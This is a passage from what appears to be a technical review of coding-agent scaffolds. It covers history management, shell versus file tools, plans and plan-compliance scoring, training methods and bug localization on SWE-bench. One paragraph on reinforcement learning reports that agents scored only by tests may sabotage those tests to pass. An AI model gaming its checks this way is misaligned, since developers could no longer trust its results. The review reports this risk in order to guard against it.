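| 96,000 tokens | Unmanaged | 24.0% | 39.6% | 51.0% | 66.2% |
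| 96,000 tokens | Two thresholds | 24.8% | 43.4% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | Unmanaged | 24.8% | 40.2% | 59.8% | 67.4% |
| 128,000 tokens | Two thresholds | 25.2% | 44.0% | 65.8% | 68.6% |

Managing the history added an average of 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000, across the models and the four management methods. On Terminal-Bench, the gain shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8.

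The gain comes mostly from runs that would otherwise have hit the context limit. Without management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, but no run overflowed under any form of management. In the smallest window, most unmanaged runs ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code. The 550B model did worst there, probably because its runs are longer. With the largest window, its median run lasted 70 turns, compared with 39 for the 30B model.

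All four ways of managing the history had similar success rates. The two-threshold procedure was the cheapest on average because dropping parts of the history early left less to summarize. However, for the 550B model at 32,000 tokens, summarizing alone resolved 58.4% of tasks at $1.25 per task, while the two-threshold procedure resolved 55.6% at $1.45.

Recall made no difference to success. Adding it to plain dropping raised the score in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three. Models rarely used the tool, and they never used it in more than half of the settings that offered it. An agent that needs a file again can open it, and the copy on disk includes any edits made since.

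### The shell and the plan

Fan and colleagues tested the other two parts with the largest window and the two-threshold procedure. The table shows SWE-bench Verified results and the average cost per task.

| Setting | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools and plan | 25.2%, $0.09 | 44.0%, $0.34 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 68.6%, $3.14 |
| Shell and plan | 10.2%, $0.03 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 69.4%, $1.11 | 45.4%, $1.72 |
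| File tools, no plan | 13.6%, $0.02 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.0%, $4.65 |

With only a shell, the 550B model did 3.6 points better at about half the cost. It made 32% fewer tool calls because it combined several operations in one command. It also wrote larger edits, with the biggest in a typical run growing from 18 lines to 54, and returned less often to files it had already changed. The saving is more certain than the gain in performance, which comes from one run per setting. Liu and Han found a statistically significant 3.4-point gap between two scaffolds in one run, but it shrank to 1.8 points when they averaged two runs.

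The 30B model failed because it kept calling file tools that it had learned in training but that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and on SWE-bench, 75.4% ended without an edit.

Mistral's score on SWE-bench fell from 68.6% to 45.4% when it had only a shell, a drop far too large to be chance. Without file tools, 32.8% of its runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% when it had them. But on Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 37.1% to 43.8% without the file tools. Even when it had file tools, Mistral used the shell for 72% of its work on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on SWE-bench.

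How much a model needs file tools depends on how well it handles a repository through a shell, and neither its size nor its overall score is a reliable guide to that. Fan and colleagues describe file tools as support for weaker models, but Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models when given them. The file tools also came with an automatic check of edited Python files and a rule that the agent must read a file before changing it. The shell had neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools themselves.

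The planning tool is a to-do list. The model writes the steps itself, marks one as in progress, and can revise the list at any time. Before each turn the scaffold shows the model the current version, without adding old versions to the history.

The list raised the 30B model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly by keeping the agent working. The median run grew from five turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended without an edit fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. The extra work raised the cost per task from $0.02 to $0.09.

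For the 550B model and Mistral, the list mainly cut costs, by 30% and 32%. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, which could be chance. Most of the turns it saved were ones the agents would have spent checking their work after the first edit. The 120B model scored 2.6 points lower with the list and cost more.

These costs assume one price for all input. Discounts like Anthropic's for recently read text would narrow the gap between long and short runs.

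### Whether other comparisons agree

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reached much the same result on memory with a different method. Its scaffold shortens old tool results once the prompt fills half the window, keeping the beginning and end of each, and interrupts an agent that repeats itself. In one Django run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, the open model Qwen3.6 resolved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with these measures and 43 without them. With about 262,000 tokens, it resolved 101 with them and 102 without. Lewis tested the measures together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from shortening.

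Recent studies of agent tools mostly compare complete scaffolds. Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent with file tools. No scaffold led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the verdict on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the verdict on 26%.

In their results, one small model, Qwen3.6-35B, worked well with a shell. It resolved about 71% of the easier tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 69.7% in Claude Code, though it is close in size to the Nemotron model whose performance collapsed.

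*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected edition of the harder benchmark, reports similar results for three open models in three scaffolds. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each varied by less than two points across scaffolds. Inkling resolved 89.9% of tasks with only a shell, and 84.1% and 91.6% in two scaffolds with file tools, so the presence of file tools cannot explain the differences in its scores. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports single attempts by four models at 58 chains of coding requests. None of three larger scaffolds clearly beat mini-SWE-agent with any model, and mini-SWE-agent was clearly better in five of the twelve comparisons.

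Newer work suggests that agents with only a shell do not always use fewer tokens. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, a scaffold with file tools. In Liu and Han's tests, the instructions and tool descriptions, which the model rereads at every step, took up only 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, against 16,600 in Claude Code. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so it used more tokens overall in mini-SWE-agent.

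### Choosing for a given model

A developer can decide whether a model needs file tools or only a shell by running it on about 50 repair tasks with only a shell and counting the runs that end without an edit. At Mistral's rate, about 16 runs would end that way, compared with at most one when Mistral had file tools. Calls to tools that do not exist are another clear sign that the model needs the interface it was trained on. If neither problem appears, the developer can choose based on cost, which the same trial can measure.

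History management is worth switching on for almost any model, because it did little harm with large context windows and kept many runs from failing with small ones. It matters most when a model with a small window runs in a scaffold with long instructions. Claude Code's instructions, for example, would fill half of a 32,000-token window before the agent had read any code. The evidence doesn't support building a recall tool.

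A to-do list is useful for a model that gives up early. For a strong model, it is a way to save money, and developers who use it this way should check that the agent still tests its final edit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that runs with testing after the last edit had roughly double the odds of success, with scaffold and run length held constant.

Detecting small differences in success rate takes many more tasks than a quick trial provides. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks could detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

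## Giving the agent a plan and getting it followed

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote its own to-do list during the run. A plan can also exist before the run starts. The scaffold's developers can put one in the system prompt, or a program can derive one from bugs the project has already fixed. The model also brings working habits from its training. These sources usually operate together and can conflict.

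The system prompt is the easiest place to put a plan, but the plan is then the same for every bug. The prompt in OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold, directs the agent to explore the code, consider several approaches, write a test for the bug, make a small change and verify it. If repeated attempts fail, the agent should list five to seven possible causes and start with the most likely. This advice is sound for any project, but it is too general to indicate where the faulty line is.

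### Plans from past patches

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Historical Patches to Repair Plans*, build a more specific plan out of a project's own history. Their system, ConRAD, has four steps:

1. **Find a similar old bug.** ConRAD compares the new issue with issues that the same project resolved before the new one appeared. It keeps the five closest in wording, and a model picks the one most useful for the new bug.
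2. **Check the match.** The model judges whether the old fix would help, make no difference or mislead. Unless it would help, ConRAD drops it and carries on without a plan.
3. **Work backwards.** The model sees the old issue together with its fix and writes out the reasoning that leads from one to the other. It does this separately for choosing the file, choosing the function and writing the patch, and then revises each step.
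4. **Reuse the reasoning.** ConRAD adds each part of the plan, along with the old issue and patch, to the matching prompt for the new bug.

Suppose Django had once fixed a pattern whose ending `$` let a newline into some other kind of input. The plan for the username bug might then be to find the validator classes, check how each pattern ends, and replace `$` with `\Z` wherever the same mistake occurs.

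Li and colleagues added these plans to Agentless, the fixed pipeline, and tested it on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The plans raised the share of tasks resolved from 27.0% to 35.6% with DeepSeek-V3, from 29.7% to 40.0% with GPT-5, and from 27.3% to 37.7% with GPT-4o. But Xia and colleagues reported 32.0% for Agentless with GPT-4o and no plans, so the real gain with that model may be under six points. The plans also helped in mini-SWE-agent, where the model chooses its own steps and GPT-5 resolved 58 of 100 tasks with plans and 48 without.

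The old patch is not much use by itself. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-4o resolved 34 with no help, 32 when it saw the old issue and patch, and 41 when it also had the plan. The full system scored 45 in another comparison on 100 tasks, so the gap between 32 and 34 means little. The check in step 2 matters more, since removing it lowered success by 2.3 to 5.6 points, depending on the model.

Other systems leave that check to the agent. *RETRACE* (2026), which reuses past fixes for failures in a project's automated builds and tests, tells the agent to check that the guidance applies to the current repository. *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents* (2026) describes plans for each stage of a repair, which the agent may revise when it finds new evidence or a test fails. *PAUSE* (2026) makes one plan from what the agent has learned so far in the current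 run, rather than from old bugs, and supplies it just before the first edit to the source code.

### Measuring whether an agent follows its plan

All these methods assume that the agent roughly follows the plan. Liu and colleagues tested this in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 SWE-agent trajectories from four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. Each model attempted 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set from SWE-bench Pro under eight versions of the plan.

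A program first labels the actions in a trajectory by phase. Reading files is navigation (N), and editing the application's code is patching (P). Writing or running a new test is reproduction (R) before the agent first edits the application's code and validation (V) afterwards. Running the project's existing tests belongs to none of the four phases. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

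A run then gets three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Phase coverage** is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- **Phase order** shows how far the phases began in the planned sequence. The program notes the step at which each phase first occurs, lists these step numbers in the order of the plan, and finds the longest series within the list that only rises. The score is the length of that series divided by the number of planned phases.
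- **Phase fidelity** falls when the agent does things outside the plan. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus any extra kinds of phase in the run.

The combined score is the cube root of their product:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

For example, suppose the agent reads files for three steps, edits the code and submits. The run includes two of the four phases, so coverage is 2/4, or 0.5. Those two are in the right sequence, so order is also 0.5. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The combined score is the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63.

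In another run the agent covers all four phases but starts with reproduction. In plan order, navigation first occurs at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. The longest rising series in that list has three of the four numbers (1, 8, 10), so order is 3/4. Coverage and fidelity are both 1, and the combined score is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91. Skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one because it reduces both coverage and order.

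The scores record which kinds of action an agent took, regardless of whether those actions worked. On the username bug, a script that System A wrote before its edit would count as reproduction even though the script crashed. Running Django's 494 existing tests was the most careful thing either agent did, but it would lower System B's fidelity score to 4/5 at best.

### What changed when the plan changed

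Liu and colleagues removed the standard four-phase plan from SWE-agent's prompt, removed or added single phases, changed the order of the phases, and repeated the plan during the run. The table shows how these changes affected the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved.

| Plan in the prompt | Effect compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Lower for all four models: slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, much more for the DeepSeek models |
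| Reproduction removed | Lower for all four, clearly so for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Validation removed | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Slightly lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more so for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Almost no change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 (191 tasks to 196), somewhat lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
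| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher across the models |

Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still worked through most of the standard phases, presumably because they had learned to in training. The DeepSeek models mostly read some files, edited the code and submitted. They had followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral-small, yet removing it hurt them the most. Even a partly followed plan seems to keep an agent working longer.

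Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan can do more harm than none. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out reproduction. They apparently treated the shorter list as an instruction to skip the step, and their success fell further than with no plan.

DeepSeek-R1's results should carry little weight in that conclusion. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction step, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, which led to repeated errors and ended the runs early. The same thing happened in 413 runs when they added a closing summary, which comes after the repair is finished. Something about the altered prompts broke the model's ability to use its tools, so we can learn little about planning from these runs.

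The reordered plan mainly showed that trained habits can override instructions. Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug before patching although the prompt put the patch first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching, as instructed. It solved five more tasks with the reordered plan, but on tasks with stable results its success rate was nearly the same, at 38.3% under the standard plan and 38% under the reordered one.

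Differences that small are within the noise. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, and the verdict changed between runs on 96 of the 497 tasks for GPT-5 mini and on 210 for DeepSeek-R1. The broad pattern held when they counted only the tasks whose verdict never changed.

High compliance also doesn't reliably indicate success. Resolved runs had significantly higher compliance than unresolved ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but there was no clear difference for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, unresolved runs tended to have higher compliance. It often skipped reproduction when the issue made the bug obvious and followed the full plan on harder bugs, which it was more likely to fail to fix.

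On SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by 13% on average. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and relied on the project's existing tests to check their patches. The DeepSeek models went back and forth between reading and editing and often never reached validation. This comparison covers only the 31 tasks that at least one model could resolve under the standard plan.

### When having no plan worked better

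Every model resolved some tasks without a plan that it had failed with one: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these were luck, as Liu and colleagues found that the model had failed all three runs under the standard plan in only 31 of the 96 cases. Devstral-small accounted for 16 of those 31.

In the inspected cases, a faulty reproduction test caused the failures. The plan required the agent to write a test before patching, and the agent kept revising its patch to satisfy the faulty test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote the correct fix.

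The username bug could easily lead an agent into this trap. The agent might submit `joe` followed by a newline through a Django form and expect the form to reject the name. By default, Django's text fields strip whitespace from both ends of the input before validating it, so the form would accept the name even after the right fix. An agent that trusted this test would keep changing a patch that was already correct.

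Liu and colleagues suspect contamination in these cases, because a model that writes the correct patch without reproducing the bug may remember the patch from its training data. They suspect the same of Devstral-small, whose performance fell relatively little when the plan omitted validation.

That is plausible for SWE-bench Verified, where models have demonstrably seen some of the answers, but these runs don't establish it. Some bugs are obvious enough from the issue that a competent programmer would fix them without a test. SWE-bench Pro doesn't settle the question either, because its tasks are both harder and less exposed, and either difference could explain why agents behave differently on it.

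### Holding a run to its plan

The standard plan sits at the top of a transcript that soon fills with file contents and error messages, and the model chooses each action based mainly on the most recent text. This is probably why repeating the plan every five steps helped. Liu and colleagues found that the reminders kept agents from straying into unrelated parts of the project.

Agents stray further from a list of steps for one particular bug than from a plan of four familiar phases. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each SWE-bench Verified task and then work in an ordinary loop with that plan in the prompt. A run passed if the agent carried out, in order, every step that the checking program could match, even if it took other actions in between. The pass rate was 25.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 23.5% with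 Qwen3.6 35B and 12.1% with Gemma 4 26B, although the plans averaged only about five steps. These figures are rough, since two people who judged a sample of runs from another benchmark often disagreed, but the difference from broad plans is clear.

Oota and colleagues then wrote the plan's structure into the program that runs the agent. In the version that did best on SWE-bench, one model call splits the job into subgoals, and the program gives each one to a separate worker. The table shows the share of tasks resolved.

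| Plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| In the prompt only | 36.0% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Enforced, as subgoals for workers | 44.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Enforced, fixed in advance | 37.2% | 30.3% | 24.7% |

The two weaker models gained from either kind of enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained only from the subgoals, and it did slightly worse with a complete plan that it could not revise than with no plan. A fixed plan has the same weakness as a fixed pipeline, because it commits the agent to a course of action before anyone has read the code.

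A scaffold can also enforce a plan one step at a time. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, presents LivePlan, in which a program checks the run against fixed rules before SWE-agent executes each action. LivePlan blocks the action and adds advice to the transcript if the agent is about to patch before looking for the fault, submit without a patch or without validation, or repeat itself in a loop. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent go ahead. For milder problems, such as more than seven consecutive steps in one phase, it only adds advice. A stronger model writes the advice, which covers only the next step.

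Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with simpler versions of itself and with SAGE, which runs the agent once, has the stronger model write a new plan from the record of that run, and runs the agent again. The figures are the shares of Python tasks on SWE-bench Pro that each method resolved.

| Guidance | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan only | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
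| New plan from an earlier run (SAGE) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Rules with stock messages | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Rules with advice from a stronger model (LivePlan) | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

Much of LivePlan's gain comes from the stronger model, since the rules with stock messages added only 1.7 to 5.8 points. But the stronger model also wrote SAGE's plans, which hurt two of the three agents. In one run, SAGE's plan called for work in a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch, on a task it had resolved with the standard plan. Wrong advice about the next step does less damage than a wrong plan, because the agent can change course at the following step.

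LivePlan's rules check only whether a phase happened, so they have the same limitation as the compliance score. They would have let System A submit, because the script it ran after its edit counts as validation.

### How training instils a workflow

A model learns repair habits from examples, and building those examples requires projects whose tests can run automatically. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists the main collections: SWE-Gym, which uses real GitHub issues; R2E-Gym, which generates tasks and tests automatically; and SWE-smith, which plants tens of thousands of artificial bugs in real code.

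The simplest method is to train the agent to imitate runs that follow the plan. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini attempt tasks taken from real code changes, and kept 3,693 successful runs out of 8,454. The scaffold accepted a submission only after the agent had changed the code and run at least one test, and the prompt encouraged reproducing the bug. As a result, 90.3% of the successful runs included a reproduction script. They then trained small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to reproduce the successful runs step by step, so these models saw the same workflow thousands of times, whether or not their own prompts described it.

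The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Source of the training runs | Number of runs | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| SWE-smith | 2,000 | 15.2% | – |
| R2E-Gym | 3,300 | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Next | 3,700 | 17.4% | 30.0% |

Training on any of the three collections lets a model that almost never succeeded solve some tasks. The differences between the collections are less certain. When Liang and colleagues trained the 7B model separately on 400 runs from SWE-Next and 400 from R2E-Gym, all by the same teacher, it resolved 8.2% and 7.8% of 500 tasks, a difference of two.

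Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The model attempts each issue many times, each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If runs that reproduce the bug and check the fix pass more often, the model should learn to do both more often without written instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the successor to the paper that trained models in a simplified Agentless, describes batches of 16 issues with 64 attempts at each. Its experiments show that training a model to write patches in a fixed pipeline improves its performance when it later works as an agent.

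This method doesn't require anyone to define good work, but it judges the agent only by the tests, which the agent may tamper with. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, calls for filtering the agent's commands, partly to stop it from sabotaging the tests in order to pass. An agent can also pass by luck. *AgentLens* (2026) estimates that between 0.5% and 23.2% of passes are lucky, depending on the model. Training datasets usually include every passing run, so models trained on them can also learn the habits behind lucky passes.

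Some developers therefore score the process as well. In *Orchard* (2026), a language model grades each run, and 85% of the grade depends on how well the agent tested its own patch. The criteria include whether the agent's test failed before the fix and whether it would catch a wrong patch. The grades rose during training, but they would rise whether the agent was getting better at repair or just at getting high grades. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a quarter of one grade on whether the agent matches an "ideal workflow" of seven steps, from running the existing tests to summarizing the changes, so training rewards the agent for following the kind of plan that could otherwise go in a system prompt.

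### Learning from hints

Both imitation of the model's own successes and reinforcement learning run short of material on hard bugs, because the model seldom solves them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, use the failures instead:

1. The model attempts each training task, and the software separates successes from failures.
2. For each failure, another model compares the attempt with the correct patch and writes a hint of two or three sentences.
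3. The original model tries again from the beginning, with the hint added to the issue. It gets no further help.
4. The model trains on the successful runs from both rounds, and the cycle repeats.

After training, the model works without hints. Wang and colleagues started with two open models that had already been trained on another model's runs to use OpenHands. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 43.0% to 51.2% and GLM-4.5-Air from 35.2% to 42.0%. Training only on the models' unaided successes gave 44.0% and 38.0%, and the best of the other methods gave 45.8% and 40.0%. Supplying the hint halfway through a run gave 47.2% and 41.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the hint arriving after the agent has committed to a bad approach, and to the resulting run mixing two ways of working, which makes it hard to learn from.

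They argue that hints teach strategy rather than facts about particular projects. The models trained only on Python. On tasks in nine other languages, the Qwen model resolved 21.0% after training with hints, compared with 18.3% after training on unaided successes. But one rival method also reached 21.0%, so the evidence that hints teach general strategy is thin.

Their sample hint supplies a missing requirement rather than a strategy. The issue is a request for a new argument called `suffixes` in pandas, a Python library for data tables. The hint gives the name that the developers chose, `result_names`, which the agent could not have worked out from the issue by planning. Part of the method's benefit may come from supplying missing requirements like this, which turns tasks that were impossible to pass into usable training runs.

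One pair of runs does show a change in working habits. The task was to let programs loop directly over the pages of a Django list. The model without hint training tried a test tool that wasn't installed, then kept trying variations of a command that printed nothing, until the software stopped it for repeating itself. The hint-trained model wrote its own small script, added a three-line method and checked the result.

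### Training in one plan, or training to follow any

Liu and colleagues argue that developers should stop training fixed workflows into models and instead teach them to follow whatever plan they receive. Their evidence comes from runs where the plan departed from the usual one. Devstral-small reproduced bugs first even when told to patch first. Existing tests at the start of a run distracted DeepSeek-V3, whose training had apparently not prepared it for that step. A company with its own rules, such as a required security check before every change, needs a model that will follow them. LivePlan's results also support teaching models to follow plans. In nearly all the cases where it turned a success into a failure, its advice was correct but the agent didn't follow it.

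The best argument on the other side comes from training. Teaching a 7B model to imitate repair runs raised its score from 1.8% to 17.4%, and no change in prompt wording has produced a comparable gain. A trained habit also persists when the transcript grows long or nobody writes a plan, which is why GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small performed nearly as well without one.

Following a plan can hurt an agent when the plan is wrong. In the SAGE runs, weaker agents followed wrong plans and failed tasks they had previously solved. ConRAD needed a filter for misleading examples, and agents following the standard plan got stuck on faulty reproduction tests. Models therefore also have to learn when to stop following a plan. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal during training but warn against maximizing it.

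The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Reproducing a bug and checking a fix are useful on most repairs, so there is little reason to leave them out of training. Requirements that vary between projects belong in the prompt, and any step that must always run belongs in the scaffold's code, where the model can't skip it. Whether a model can learn to follow unfamiliar plans in general remains untested, and neither of the group's two papers trains a model to do so. A fair test would have to include plans that are wrong and count how often the model notices.

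## Finding the code to change

The standard plan begins with navigation because most of a repository is unrelated to any one bug. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that the gold patch changes an average of 1.25 files in SWE-bench Verified and 3.85 in the bug tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Localization is the search for those files and for the functions and lines to change inside them.

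### Searching by text, name and structure

The simplest method is to search the text of the files. Fan and colleagues' scaffold has separate tools for listing a folder, finding files by name, searching their contents and reading a file with line numbers. A model with only a shell does the same with commands such as `find` and `grep`. The title of Grosse's report contains the word `UsernameValidator`, and a text search for it finds both faulty classes, along with every import and test that mentions them.

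Some agents, such as AutoCodeRover, look up classes and functions by name instead. *A^2Agent* (2026), a paper on training models to localize bugs, lists several such toolsets. RepoSearcher can fetch the body of a named class or method. RepoNavigator's only tool jumps from a name in a file to the code that defines it.

A language server does this more exactly. It is a program that analyses a project and can find, for example, the lines that call a given function. Microsoft introduced a standard protocol so that one language server could work with many code editors. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes giving agents access to language servers.

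*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared language servers with text search on six issues from requests, a Python library. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right files every time with either tool, but used 6% more tokens with the language server. When Opus had both, it never used the language server. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 used 26% fewer tokens with the language server, because text search gave it many irrelevant matches to read.

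The language server did better than text search when the task was to find every caller of a function. With text search, 24% of the callers Opus reported were false, and with the language server none were. Opus missed about a third of the real callers either way. The benefit depended on how common the name was. In one web framework, text search was right 7% of the time for `parseAccept` and always right for `decodeBase64`, where the language server added nothing. The samples are small, but they suggest trying text search first and turning to a language server when the search returns too many matches.

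A repository graph records how the parts of a project connect, such as which file contains a class and which functions call each other. LocAgent, one of the tools Shi and colleagues describe, has a model move through such a graph to find code related to an issue. CoSIL explores the links between modules first, then those between functions, dropping unrelated paths as it goes. Graphs are most useful when a bug report describes a symptom far from its cause. If Grosse had written only that Django's user model accepts a newline, an agent could have followed the link from the model to the validator it uses.

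### Scoring a location

Researchers usually score localization against the gold patch. A program extracts the files, classes and functions that the patch changes and compares them with the agent's ranked answers. There are four common scores:

- Accuracy at *k* is usually the share of tasks in which the first *k* answers include every gold location. *SWE-Adept* (2026) reports it for three files and five functions.
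- Recall is the share of gold locations that appear among the answers.
- Precision is the share of the answers that are gold locations.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, or 0 if there is none.

For the username bug, the gold lines are 10 and 20. If a tool returns lines 9, 10 and 11 in that order, its recall is 1/2, its precision is 1/3 and its reciprocal rank is 1/2.

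Localization tools find the right file more often than the right function. *IssueExec* (2026) first finds tests related to an issue and then the code those tests run. With GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, its first answer had a recall of 70.1% for files, 58.4% for modules and 41.1% for functions. *SHERLOC* (2026) names the right file first on 84.3% of the same tasks.

The gold patch is an imperfect standard for judging whether an agent found the right code. Shi and colleagues found that 8.2% of the patches in SWE-bench Verified change nothing inside an existing function. The username fix is one of these, because its pattern is in the body of a class. Another 20% of patches only add lines, so the buggy code has no faulty line to find. A bug can also be fixed correctly in different places. When a model fixed the same bug more than once, the fixes changed different files in 11.6% of cases and different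 lines in 39.3%. SHERLOC's developers deal with part of the problem by scoring ranges of line numbers, which need not match any function.

### Ranking lines by test results

If a project has a failing test, a program can compare the lines that failing and passing tests run. A line that runs mostly in failing tests is suspicious. A widely used measure of this is the Ochiai formula:

```
score = ef / sqrt((ef + nf) × (ef + ep))
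```

Here `ef` is the number of failing tests that run the line, `nf` is the number of failing tests that don't, and `ep` is the number of passing tests that run it. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the line and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs it. The table shows three lines in a project with two failing and seven passing tests.

| Which tests run the line | ef | nf | ep | Score |
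|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both failing tests and one passing test | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 |
| One failing test only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71 |
| All nine tests | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 / √(2 × 9) = 0.47 |

This method would not have found the username bug, because no existing test exposed it. Even with a test for the newline, the scores would not single out the line that defines the pattern. Python runs that line when it loads the file, so it runs for every test that uses the file. A name ending in a newline then passes through the same lines as `joe`, because Django wrongly accepts it too.

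The rankings are often wrong on other bugs too. In *HAFixAgent*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran Ochiai on 827 Java bugs and 361 Python bugs. For only about 30% of the bugs, the ten top-ranked lines included one that the developers changed.

### Using version history

The command `git blame` shows which commit, or recorded change, last modified a suspicious line, and that commit may have introduced the bug. HAFixAgent looks up this commit before the repair starts and adds one of three things to the prompt: the names of all functions in the files that the commit changed, the faulty function before and after the commit, or the commit's changes to the files. If the bug is missing code, the agent uses the history of the nearest earlier line within five lines.

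When Shi, Li and colleagues gave the agent the exact lines to fix, commit history helped weaker models most. On 854 Java bugs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fixed 522 without history and 545 with the best kind, a difference that could be due to chance. Devstral-Small-2 improved from 218 to 330 and Qwen3-Coder-Next from 129 to 212. Most of these gains disappeared when the agent relied on Ochiai's ranking. The best kind of history then clearly beat no history in only one of six combinations of model and benchmark. A wrong line leads to an unrelated commit, and the weaker models probably followed the misleading history.

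The study also counts every bug fixed with at least one of the three kinds of history. By that count, DeepSeek fixed 679 of 827 Java bugs with Ochiai's locations, compared with 466 without history. But this compares three attempts with one, and a fair comparison would need three runs without history. The run without history also fixed over 120 bugs that each history run missed, and chance differences between runs would produce much the same pattern. The study used the least random setting for the models, which reduces such differences but may not remove them.

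### Whether a location helps

A better ranking is only useful if it leads to more repairs. Shi and colleagues tested six localization tools by adding each one's answers to the bug description given to mini-SWE-agent. They ran three models on SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J, for 16,248 runs including those without a tool's answers. The success rate fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of tool and model. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.45 percentage points to a gain of 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

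Without help, the agents reached a correct file in 88.6% to 99.4% of runs, and the tools mainly got them there up to two steps sooner. Repairs usually took fewer tokens with the tools, but in 13 of the 18 combinations, running the tools cost more than this saved.

Wrong suggestions did some harm. When none of the suggested files was correct, most agents still started with them. In 13 of the 18 combinations, more than half of these agents later reached a correct file, but on Defects4J, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in fewer than half of such runs.

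Correct locations matter more to a fixed pipeline because it cannot search again. *RGFL* (2026) improved how Agentless selects files and the code within them, and the modified pipeline resolved 291 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 258.

Telling a free agent exactly which code to change helps it only modestly. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the functions or classes that the gold patch changes, a description of why the bug happens, or both. They also tested it on Verified issues after a model had removed clues to the location. The table shows the share of tasks resolved.

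| Tasks | No help | Correct functions or classes | Cause of the bug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
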